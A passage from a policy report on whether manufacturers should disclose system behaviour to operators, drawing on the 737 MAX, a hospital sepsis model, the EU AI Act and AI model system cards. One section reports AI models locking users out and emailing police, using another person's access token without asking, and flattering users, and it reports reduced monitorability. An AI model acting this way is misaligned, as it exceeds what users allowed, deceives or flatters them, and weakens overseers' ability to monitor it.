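The FAA must also independently review whatever training the manufacturer proposes. The training group examined Boeing's proposal for the MAX but relied on an outdated description of MCAS. An independent reviewer given the same description could have reached the same conclusion.

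Section 44743 also deals with the four-second assumption. It will bar the FAA from certifying a new airliner, or a new version of an existing one, unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about how quickly pilots respond to abnormal conditions. The manufacturer must base these assumptions on tests, analysis or other technical evidence, and take account of what human factors experts generally accept. This requirement would have made Boeing's assumption much harder to defend. It takes effect only after the FAA issues regulations on pilot response times.

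### Getting the information to the right people at the FAA

In 2016 Boeing's disclosures reached some of the FAA's airworthiness staff but not the group that decided on training. The duty in section 44704(e) would not necessarily have prevented this, because a manufacturer satisfies it by informing the agency. Other parts of the Act deal with what happens once the agency has been informed.

Congress told the FAA to write regulations for manufacturers that make a significant change to an existing airliner. These must require the manufacturer to assess the change's effect on the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times, to update the assessment if the design changes again, and to give the FAA the underlying data and assumptions. Staff from both the Aircraft Certification Service, which approves designs, and the Flight Standards Service, which deals with pilots and operations, must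 then review the assessment. If this had happened with the enlarged MCAS, Flight Standards staff would have seen that it now operated at low speed.

The FAA must also assemble a team for each application to certify a transport aircraft, with representatives of both services and experts in human factors, flight controls and software. The team advises on new technology and on which safety findings the FAA should make itself rather than delegate, and the FAA must respond to each recommendation in writing. Such a team might have objected when the FAA let Boeing approve the corrected safety analysis of the MAX's flight control computer.

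Congress wanted manufacturers applying to amend a certificate to list all the new and changed systems they know of in a single document. This would have helped the FAA, which learned about the MAX in fragments, but it would not have helped with a change that Boeing made years later. The FAA also has to decide how far certain features should prevent a manufacturer from certifying an aircraft as a version of an old one, including software that the aircraft needs for acceptable handling because of a physical change. For the MAX, the FAA would have had to consider whether Boeing could still certify it as a 737 given its larger engines and MCAS.

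Congress also went beyond disclosure. Since 27 December 2022, the FAA may not certify a new transport aircraft unless its alerting system distinguishes between levels of urgency and helps the crew decide what to do first. Applications made before 27 December 2020 are exempt. For the MAX, Congress instead set deadlines for approved safety enhancements, counted from the date the FAA certifies the 737-10, the longest version. Three years after that date, nobody may fly a MAX without them.

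### A rule the FAA has not finished

Section 44704(e) mostly applies to the FAA, which must require manufacturers to provide the information. The agency decides the form, manner and timing. In January 2024, three years after the Act, the FAA proposed a regulation for this purpose. The proposal covers what manufacturers tell the agency and adds no requirement for pilots' manuals.

Under the proposal, an applicant would submit its safety-critical information within a year of applying or six months before the date it wants its certificate, whichever came first. It would then have three business days to report anything that materially altered that information. The leaders of the MAX programme approved the enlarged MCAS on Wednesday, 30 March 2016. Under this rule, Boeing would have had to tell the FAA by Monday, 4 April, more than four months before the training group provisionally settled on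 level B.

The FAA proposed a lighter duty for companies that already hold certificates. They would have 90 days after the rule took effect to submit information that they knew about and had not submitted before, followed by the same three-day deadline for new discoveries. A company would "know" something if it was known to any of the following people:

- an employee authorised to act for the FAA;
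- a current manager, including a project manager, or a responsible agent of the company;
- any other employee with authority over certification or involvement in it.

The company would not have to interview former employees or reassess its old designs. This keeps the cost down, but the rule would not uncover a danger that the company had never looked for, or one that only retired engineers remembered.

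Existing holders would also not have to resubmit information they had already given to an organisation authorised to act for the FAA. Since most US manufacturers are such organisations, information could count as submitted even if it had only passed from one part of a company to another. The FAA reasoned that Congress did not intend to require direct submission retroactively. This sensibly avoids duplicate paperwork, but it leaves a gap for the aircraft most people fly on today.

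The agency expected the rule to cost very little because manufacturers already submit most of the information in other forms. It hoped to receive the information earlier and more clearly labelled, which matters because poor labelling and late disclosure were a large part of what went wrong with MCAS.

The FAA invited comments on the deadlines and on how to combine the new reports with existing ones, and gave people more time to reply in *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2024). The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), last updated on 15 September 2026, includes no final rule on disclosure, and the only final rule it lists concerns cockpit voice recorders.

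In the meantime, the FAA has relied on temporary guidance. It issued the first version of *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2023) in November 2023, with a printed expiry date of 19 November 2024. It issued the second on 17 March 2025, leaving a gap on paper of almost four months. It issued the third on 24 March 2026 and listed it as active that spring.

In its current notice, the FAA asks applicants to identify their safety-critical information in the certification plan and keep it up to date. They need not report speculative ideas, but should tell the agency once a change is more likely than not to go ahead. The FAA states that the notice does not have the force of law and that the agency is still working on the regulation. The notice covers applicants for new and amended certificates, but not companies that already hold one. It reproduces the statute's provisions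 on disclosure to the FAA but omits the paragraph on manuals.

It is therefore unclear how much of the Act the FAA could enforce today. A manufacturer accused of withholding information could argue that the agency had never formally required it. The FAA could reply that the statute provides for penalties, and that older rules already require manufacturers to prove that their designs are safe and to report certain defects. The requirement for manuals is easier to enforce, because the FAA approves flight manuals and can refuse one that omits a system that acts without a pilot's command.

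The FAA has begun a larger revision of its standards for transport aircraft. In June 2026 it proposed changes that it called "both deregulatory and relieving". They would reduce the need for special conditions, the individual rules the FAA writes for features it did not foresee when it set its standards. The FAA expects safety to stay the same or improve. Although the proposal is not about disclosure, special conditions are one way an unusual system comes to the attention of specialists.

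The European Union ties pilot training more closely to design approval. Under its 2014 rules, a manufacturer must submit "operational suitability data", which include a minimum training syllabus for pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves the data, and the manufacturer must make them available to airlines. The manufacturer therefore has a direct duty to its customers, which section 44704(e) does not impose. European pilots were still not told about MCAS before the Lion Air crash, because the syllabus, too, depends on what the manufacturer discloses.

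### The cockpit door

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. The cockpit door flew open as the cabin lost pressure. The pilots returned to Portland and everyone survived. A few days later, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that Boeing had designed the door to open in a rapid loss of pressure, that nobody had told the crew, and that Boeing would change the manual.

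The door is designed to open because, if the cabin suddenly loses pressure and the cockpit does not, the difference can damage the structure between them. Opening the door lets the pressure equalise. But pilots normally rely on a locked door to keep intruders out, so a crew that sees it burst open during an emergency has to wonder whether someone has forced it, just as they must put on oxygen masks and descend.

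Paragraph (3) would probably not have required Boeing to describe this feature. The door acts without a command from the crew, but it does not control the aircraft or change its flight path or airspeed. If Boeing had concluded that the door's failure to open could cause a catastrophe, it would have had to tell the FAA about that failure, but not the pilots.

### Smoke from the engine

The MAX's LEAP-1B engines contain a load reduction device. If the fan at the front is severely damaged, for instance by a bird, the device separates it from the rest of the engine so that its vibrations do not damage the surrounding structure. The separation can also let oil into the air flowing through the engine. Because the engine supplies air to the cockpit and cabin, the resulting smoke can reach the people on board.

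This happened twice to Southwest Airlines in 2023, near Havana in March and near New Orleans in December, according to Aviation Week's *NTSB Urges Swift Action, More Awareness On CFM Leap Safety System*. On the second flight, smoke filled the cockpit. In 2024 Boeing added an explanation of the device to the flight crew operating manual. It also gave pilots instructions for limiting the smoke in the quick reference handbook, the book of checklists they use in flight.

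The instructions did not reach everyone. NTSB investigators spoke to several pilots who flew the aircraft and concluded that some might not be fully aware of the two incidents. On 18 June 2025 the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation that the FAA make sure airlines informed their crews. In *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines*, the NTSB found that pilots could reduce the amount of smoke themselves. They needed to know how in advance because the device could activate during take-off or landing, when they would already be dealing with a damaged engine and have little time to look anything up.

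Boeing and the engine's manufacturer, CFM International, were developing software to close a valve in the air supply automatically, faster than a pilot could. The NTSB also asked the FAA and EASA to require the software once it was ready. It asked regulators to find out whether related engines on the Airbus A320neo and the Chinese C919 had the same problem.

Seven months earlier, the FAA had decided that the planned software and the interim instructions were enough. Aviation Week reported that some airlines and pilots' groups agreed, while others wanted faster action because an engine failure combined with a smoke-filled cockpit would be much harder to handle than either alone. In June 2025 the companies expected to have the software ready in the first quarter of 2026. That date has passed, but it is unconfirmed whether they met it or how many engines now have the software.

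Section 44704(e) covers this device only indirectly, because it applies to aircraft certificates and CFM's engine has its own certificate. Boeing holds the aircraft's certificate, so it would have to report smoke in the cockpit to the FAA if it concluded that the result could be hazardous. But paragraph (3) probably does not require a description in the manual, because the device acts on an engine that has already failed and the danger comes from smoke rather than a change in flight path. Boeing still added a description after two incidents.

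Boeing had designed the door, and the FAA had certified the engine, before Congress passed the Act. The statute covers holders of existing certificates as well as applicants, and paragraph (3) has no exemption for older aircraft. But the FAA's proposal would require existing holders to submit only what they know and have not already submitted, and its current guidance does not cover existing holders. Neither discovery therefore shows that a manufacturer broke the new law. Congress defined what pilots must be told by whether a function affects the flight path, but the discoveries show that pilots can also be badly surprised by a function that affects their ability to see, breathe or communicate.

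There is little direct evidence of how the Act has worked where it clearly applies, because a function that a manufacturer disclosed early and described properly would attract no attention, and one that it still concealed would not yet be known. The load reduction device provides better evidence, but only about whether information in a manual reaches pilots. More than a year after the second incident, the NTSB still thought that some pilots had missed the information, although it was already in the manual. A requirement to put a description there would not have solved that problem.

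### The criminal case against Boeing

In 2021, the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by deceiving the FAA. It did not charge the company with deceiving pilots or causing the crashes. If Boeing had fully described MCAS to the FAA and the two had then agreed to leave it out of the manual, this charge would have had no basis, even though pilots would have known just as little.

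The case ended without a trial of the company. WTOP, a news station in Washington, published an Associated Press account of its course:

- In 2021 prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if Boeing paid a settlement and took steps to comply with anti-fraud laws.
- In 2024 they concluded that Boeing had violated the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal and told the two sides to resume negotiations.
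- In May 2025 they returned with an agreement under which Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures. Prosecutors asked to drop the charge.
- In November 2025 O'Connor dismissed the case.

The prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing entirely. That was a real risk, since a jury had already acquitted the chief technical pilot. O'Connor found that the prosecutors had not acted in bad faith. He also said the law did not let him refuse the dismissal merely because he disagreed with the government about whether the deal served the public interest.

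Dozens of families appealed, arguing that prosecutors had not properly consulted them and had violated the Crime Victims' Rights Act. Boeing's lawyer replied that more than 60 other families actively supported the deal. In March 2026 three judges of the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals unanimously ruled against the families who had appealed. In May the court refused to rehear the case and said it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal, as Curley (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360.

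Boeing accepted the government's statement of facts in 2021, so what its two technical pilots concealed is on the public record without a trial. But no jury decided whether the company itself had committed a crime, and the case set no precedent on what a manufacturer owes the people who fly its aircraft. The $1.1 billion in the 2025 agreement is far more than the FAA could normally collect under the 2020 Act. The threat of prosecution may therefore deter a manufacturer more than the Act's civil penalties, but only where prosecutors can show that it intended to deceive.

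Families have also sued Boeing for compensation. In a US courtroom in August 2026, Naoise Connolly Ryan heard the company admit full responsibility for the crash of Ethiopian 302, which killed her husband Mick, a UN worker, according to Finn (2026) in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*. Finn reports that she felt vindicated by the court's decision. Such an admission spares a family from having to prove that Boeing was at fault. It also usually leaves the jury to decide only the amount of compensation, so the trial may reveal little more about who at Boeing knew what, or why the company did not tell pilots.

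## What are the people who deploy and supervise AI systems told?

An aircraft manufacturer can in principle list everything an automatic flight control does, because its engineers wrote the rules the control follows. An AI system that learns from examples gets its behaviour from its training data, and its developer discovers most of that behaviour by testing. No set of tests covers everything users will do, so any list the developer makes of the system's failure modes will be incomplete.

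The people who buy and supervise these systems therefore need test results with enough detail to interpret them, including which data the developer used, what it measured and where the system did badly. They also need to know what nobody has tested. A hospital whose patients are older or sicker than those in the developer's tests cannot assume that the results apply to its own patients.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

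Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive it if treatment starts early. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that scores a patient's risk of sepsis using data from their record. The hospital's software can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model by 2021, although independent researchers had published little about how well it worked.

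Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays, or about 7 per cent. The researchers set the alert threshold at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended.

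| | Number of stays | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 | 18% of all stays |
| Sepsis cases the model flagged | 843 | 33% of sepsis cases |
| Sepsis cases the model missed | 1,709 | 67% of sepsis cases |
| Sepsis cases it flagged in which doctors had not given antibiotics promptly | 183 | 7% of sepsis cases |

Only 12 per cent of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. The last row is the best measure of what the model added, because it leaves out patients whom doctors were already treating.

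Epic had reported much better accuracy. Researchers often summarise a model like this by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's documents gave figures between 0.76 and 0.83, while the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, describes the 0.63 as poor discrimination.

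Timing probably explains much of the gap. The Michigan researchers counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they included scores from up to three hours afterwards, the AUC rose to 0.80. By then a doctor may already have ordered tests or drugs, and a model can detect those orders in the patient's record. Epic's figures could therefore have been correct but misleading to a hospital that wanted an early warning. The hospital needed to know when Epic had taken the scores, relative to the onset of sepsis, as well as how accurate they were.

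Epic disputed the study. It said that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it, and that their administrators could see its full formula and inputs. But a hospital cannot tell from the formula how many cases the model will miss, and giving administrators access does not inform the nurses who receive the alerts.

Outside tests of the first version at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The same paper points out that many researchers evaluate such models per patient, for instance by each patient's highest score, although staff have to respond to individual predictions as they arrive.

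Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, whereas each hospital trains the second on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a large improvement, but the results varied widely between institutions, and most alerts were still false.

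A model can have a high AUC and still raise mostly false alarms when the disease is uncommon. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and that a model correctly classifies 80 per cent of those with sepsis and 80 per cent of those without. It flags 56 patients who have sepsis and 186 who do not, so the share of alerts that are correct is

56 ÷ (56 + 186) ≈ 0.23.

The number of false alarms also matters for safety, because ward staff who get three false alarms for every real one could learn to dismiss alarms, as technicians did with the Therac-25's error messages.

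Local training makes disclosure harder. Epic can describe how it built the second version, but no single accuracy figure applies to hundreds of differently trained copies. The study of the four health systems therefore advises hospitals to test the model on their own patients, and notes that health systems commonly install such tools without this testing.

### The label that US hospitals are losing

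Since January 2025 a federal rule has required certified electronic health record software in the US to show users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool that comes with it. Many people in the industry call this standard set of facts a model card. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software. Certification is voluntary, but most suppliers seek it because hospitals need certified software for Medicare's Promoting Interoperability Program.

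Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, says the attributes covered who built and paid for the tool, its known risks, how the developer validated it, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, adds that developers had to describe the training and test data and name unsuitable uses. They had to write all this in plain language and make it available on screen or through a link. They also had to manage the risks of their tools.

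The rule did not require anyone outside the company to test a tool, and a developer without an external validation could mark that entry as unavailable. Even that would have been useful for the first Epic model, because a hospital's buyers would have known that the published accuracy figure came from the company itself.

In December 2024, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* encouraged clinicians to ask their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, ONC proposed removing the requirement to provide them. It received more than 6,400 comments on the wider package of changes, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, and the American Hospital Association asked it to keep the requirement as it was. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of those who commented on the requirement opposed its removal.

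ONC dropped many of its other proposals but kept this one in the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which it published on 28 October. From 28 December, developers will no longer have to supply the attributes, let users see or change them, or carry out the risk management, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. The requirement will have lasted just under two years.

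ONC's main argument was that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients. That is plausible, but commenters pointed out that the cards also served the hospital staff who choose software and oversee its safety. For example, the committee that decides whether to switch on a sepsis alert, and at what score, has time to read a model card and the power to act on it. Aircraft safety assessments are also written for people other than the pilots, who do not read them in flight.

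ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination in patient care. But the FDA does not review many of the tools built into health records. *Nonalgorithmic* notes that this leaves only the discrimination rule for those tools, and a tool can treat every group of patients alike while missing two-thirds of sepsis cases in each.

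Another reason was the cost to developers. The government estimates savings of about $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven. ONC assumes developers will spend the savings on new technology rather than lower their prices, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). If so, hospitals would pay the same and have to do more of the checking themselves.

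The information may remain available, because developers have already written it and the rule does not forbid them to keep publishing it. Hospitals can also require it in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic recommends that they demand it again with every model update. A large university hospital can probably insist on such a clause more easily than a small rural one. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in its next set of rules, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). It is unclear whether ONC will propose any new disclosure requirements.

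### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has moved in the other direction, though slowly. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education and credit decisions, and some AI in products that already need a safety approval. Article 13 requires the developer to give deployers instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must cover:

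- the system's intended purpose;
- how accurate it is, how the developer measured this, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including predictable misuse, in which it could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people and what data it needs;
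- changes to the system that the developer had already planned when it assessed the system's compliance;
- how people should supervise it, and how often it needs maintenance and software updates.

This is closer to a flight manual than ONC's attributes were, because it covers when the system goes wrong as well as its average performance. It also suits a machine-learning system, since a developer can report known limits without claiming to have found them all. But it depends on what the developer knows or could foresee. Like the American rule, it does not require independent researchers to test every system before customers use it.

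Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that the people supervising it can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This last requirement may achieve little by itself, since in experiments people often accepted a system's wrong advice even when they could see its calculations.

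Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act therefore makes the developer responsible for the instructions and the deployer for the training. It has no equivalent of the FAA's Flight Standardization Board, which tests a training course on pilots before airlines use it.

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in products covered by EU safety legislation from 2 August 2028. Until then, a European deployer has to rely on contracts and other laws.

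#### Companies that build on someone else's model

Many AI products run on another company's general-purpose model. A firm might build a customer service assistant on a model from OpenAI or Google, and the model's developer cannot know every use its customers will find. Article 53 of the Act requires the developer to give these firms documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market, and most open-source models are exempt.

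Under Annex XII, the developer must at least describe the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable uses, its architecture and number of parameters, and the form and maximum length of its inputs and outputs. The developer must also explain what technical means a customer needs to build the model into a product, and where the training data came from.

The list in Annex XII omits test results and known failures, which appear in Annex XI, the list of what developers of the most powerful models must prepare for regulators. A customer could argue that it cannot understand a model's limitations without this information, and the main text of Article 53 supports that argument. But a developer could fill in every item in Annex XII without mentioning anything the model does badly. A regulator may then know more about the model's failures than the companies selling products based on it, much as some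 FAA engineers knew more about the 737 MAX than the airlines did.

Article 53 also leaves out organisations that use a finished product. A law firm that buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff is a deployer and does not build anything, so the article does not require the model's developer to give the firm any documentation.

### What developers publish voluntarily

Developers often publish more than Annex XII requires. When a large AI company releases a new model, it usually issues a system card, a report on the tests it ran and their results. Some cards include findings that could put off customers.

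Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reports that the model frequently took drastic action in tests where it had command-line access, found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and was instructed to "take initiative" or "act boldly". Its actions included locking users out of systems and emailing journalists and the police. Anthropic advised customers to be careful with such instructions. Like a good flight manual entry, this disclosure gives the trigger, the effect and a precaution.

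Its card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports similar problems in the company's own use of the model. In one case the model needed to log in to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and it searched for and used someone else's access token instead of asking the user to log in. A deployer who reads this has good reason to limit which passwords and tokens the model can reach.

OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra (2026) discloses reduced monitorability. Monitorability is how well a person or program can detect misbehaviour by observing a model, especially by reading the reasoning it writes before acting. Deployers who rely on such monitoring have a weaker safeguard if they switch to a less monitorable model. They would be unlikely to discover this in an ordinary trial, because a monitor that misses something raises no alarm. As with the angle-of-attack alert that did not work on most 737 MAX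 aircraft, the absence of an alarm would seem to mean that nothing was wrong.

A system card is still a poor substitute for instructions. The card for Claude Opus 4 has more than 100 pages, and much of it concerns dangers, such as help with biological weapons, that a company using the model to answer customers' emails will never face. The developer chooses which tests to run and which results to print, and no regulator has to approve the card, whereas the FAA approves flight manuals. The card also describes the model rather than the deployer's product, which may behave in ways the developer never saw once the deployer adds its own instructions, documents and tools.

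#### How much do developers disclose overall?

Two research projects compare companies' disclosures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators covered how a company built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release.

The average score was 40, down from 58 in the previous year's index. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers had changed some of the indicators and added companies new to the index, so the fall may not mean that companies had become more secretive. Developers were least open about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models and with what effect. Information about use and its effects matters most to a deployer, because it could reveal failures that other customers have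 already had. A high total score is less useful, because a company can earn many points for describing its data and energy use while leaving out an awkward test result.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or changing software with little supervision. It records 45 kinds of information about each agent, collected from public sources and correspondence with the developers, and gives no overall score.

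The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about tests by outsiders for 23. Developers had published safety tests of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents that worked most independently. The other developers may have run tests without publishing them, but their customers could not tell. Many agents run on a model that has its own system card, but that document contains little information about what happens once another company connects the model to a browser and a payment card.

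### When the model changes after the customer has tested it

Software companies can change an AI model on their own servers without the customer installing anything, so a deployer who tests a model in March may be using a different one in April.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and tended to endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check.

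The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the favourable results. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle changes in future and to explain their known limitations.

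An announcement would have told users that the model had changed, though it would not have warned them about the flattery, which OpenAI had not recognised. Anyone who noticed odd behaviour would then have had an obvious explanation to check. People who thought the model was the same as the week before were more likely to blame their own question or believe the praise.

OpenAI announced a later change in advance but did not notify users each time it took effect. At the start of September 2025 it said that ChatGPT would soon pass some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. Later that month users noticed that the switching had begun, and many complained. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system decided message by message and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if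 they asked. In this report's terms the switch was an uncommanded function, and users had to suspect it before they could ask ChatGPT to confirm it.

OpenAI had a good reason for the switch, since it believed the other model would respond better to someone in distress. It could have made the switch and still shown a visible note beside the answer. The note would have helped anyone relying on the chosen model's particular behaviour, such as a clinic that had tested that model for conversations with patients.

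Behaviour can also change without anyone intending it. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse. One fault, which sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Anthropic admitted that its tests had not detected the decline users were reporting. The faults were hard to recognise from outside because they affected only some users, so each customer saw bad answers only occasionally.

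Businesses that connect their own software to a model have some protection. OpenAI and other developers let them request a dated version, which is supposed to stay the same until the developer retires it. This prevents surprises like the April update, but not server faults. When that version is retired, the customer has to test the replacement and needs the developer to say what has changed.

### Who hears about incidents?

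A developer with thousands of customers can see patterns of failure that no single customer can, as AECL could have with the Therac-25. Laws on AI incidents now exist, but most require reports to a government.

| Law | Who must report what | Who receives it | Applies now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes |
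| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents | National authorities | No, postponed with the other high-risk duties |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Developers of high-risk systems that do not comply with the Act must correct or withdraw them and say so | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers | No, postponed with the other high-risk duties |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Yes, since January 2026 |

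Only Article 20 requires a developer to inform the organisations using its system, and it will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, the duty depends on the developer concluding that its system breaks the Act's rules. A company convinced that its system could not have caused an injury, as AECL was when the Yakima hospital asked about a patient's burn, would not have to inform the organisations using it.

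Customers therefore mostly depend on what developers choose to publish. Anthropic's account of the borrowed access token reached customers in 2026 because the company was writing a system card for a model launch. The card is useful to someone deciding whether to adopt the model. But developers have no similar routine for reporting a failure discovered three months after the launch, and a deployer who has already read the card has little reason to open it again.

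Government customers do not always pass on what they learn either. In 2026 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began a six-state pilot called WISeR, in which AI systems help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI suppliers over late decisions, apparently inaccurate denials and a website for doctors that was not ready. It did not announce the demands. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit and released them in October, according to Nonalgorithmic.

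In Texas the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and the share rose to 84 per cent after clinicians had reviewed the rest. They therefore reversed

(84 − 62) ÷ (100 − 62) ≈ 58 per cent

of the cases that the AI had not approved. The suppliers earn part of their pay from the savings on denied treatments. A clinician who knew both facts would have good reason to examine each refusal closely, and a doctor whose request had failed would have good reason to challenge it.

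## Should manufacturers be required to disclose system behaviour to operators?

The dispute is over who should decide what operators are told, since few people would defend keeping an operator ignorant of a dangerous function. Congress settled part of this question for airliners in 2020, but many other manufacturers, including most AI developers, still largely decide for themselves. Mandatory disclosure would legally require them to give specified information to a regulator, an operating organisation or an operator.

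### Arguments for a duty

A manufacturer that relies on pilots to stop a fault can often build a simpler machine. In return, it should give them whatever they need to respond as it expects. This argument is hard to reject because a company can avoid the obligation by building a machine that stays safe when the operator does nothing.

This argument for disclosure also has a limited scope. The response that a manufacturer assumes may require operators only to recognise a symptom and use a switch. Boeing could claim that pilots had the information they needed for this, since they already had a checklist for a runaway stabilizer. However, there is evidence that crews did not reliably recognise the fault among the other alarms. The argument therefore supports a duty to test assumptions about operators as much as a duty to describe functions to them. It does not cover hazards that the manufacturer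 left out of its assessment, as AECL left out programming errors in the Therac-25.

Another argument is about blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to control, which protects the technology's reputation.

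One of Elish's examples is Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. At extreme angles the computer rejected its own readings as invalid, so the stall warning stopped. It came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

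Elish thinks the rules encourage this. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the automation does. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that could have failed.

Fairness is an awkward reason for disclosure, however, because operators are easier to blame for what follows once a manufacturer has told them about a hazard. After the crash of Ethiopian 302, the NTSB pointed out that Boeing had informed every MAX operator four months earlier. A lack of information was not the Air France pilots' main problem either. Elish believes they had enough but were badly placed to use it. Fairness therefore requires that operators can act on what they learn. If a company could meet its duty by posting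 a document that nobody reads, the law might shift more of the blame onto operators.

Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and does not claim that the public always blames operators. In the Therac-25 case, newspapers blamed the computer, partly because investigators had already traced the fault by the time the story became public.

Informed operators also find more faults. The captain of Lion Air 043, who had never heard of MCAS, attributed its behaviour to Speed Trim, and his report did not lead the engineer to the bad sensor. If each operator who meets a fault has a probability *r* of recognising and reporting it, the first report will come, on average, at the fault's 1/*r*th occurrence. That is the 20th occurrence if one operator in 20 reports it, and the fourth if one in four does.

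Finding faults takes more than knowledge. Fritz Hager reproduced the Therac-25 fault at Tyler with almost no help from AECL, because he had the machine, the technician and a strong reason to persist. Better-informed users may also send in more false reports that somebody has to investigate. The argument that disclosure helps users find faults is strongest for maintenance engineers and hospital physicists, who have time to investigate an odd event afterwards. Manufacturers also benefit from their reports, so it is fair to ask why a law would be needed to make manufacturers share information.

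### Would the market produce disclosure by itself?

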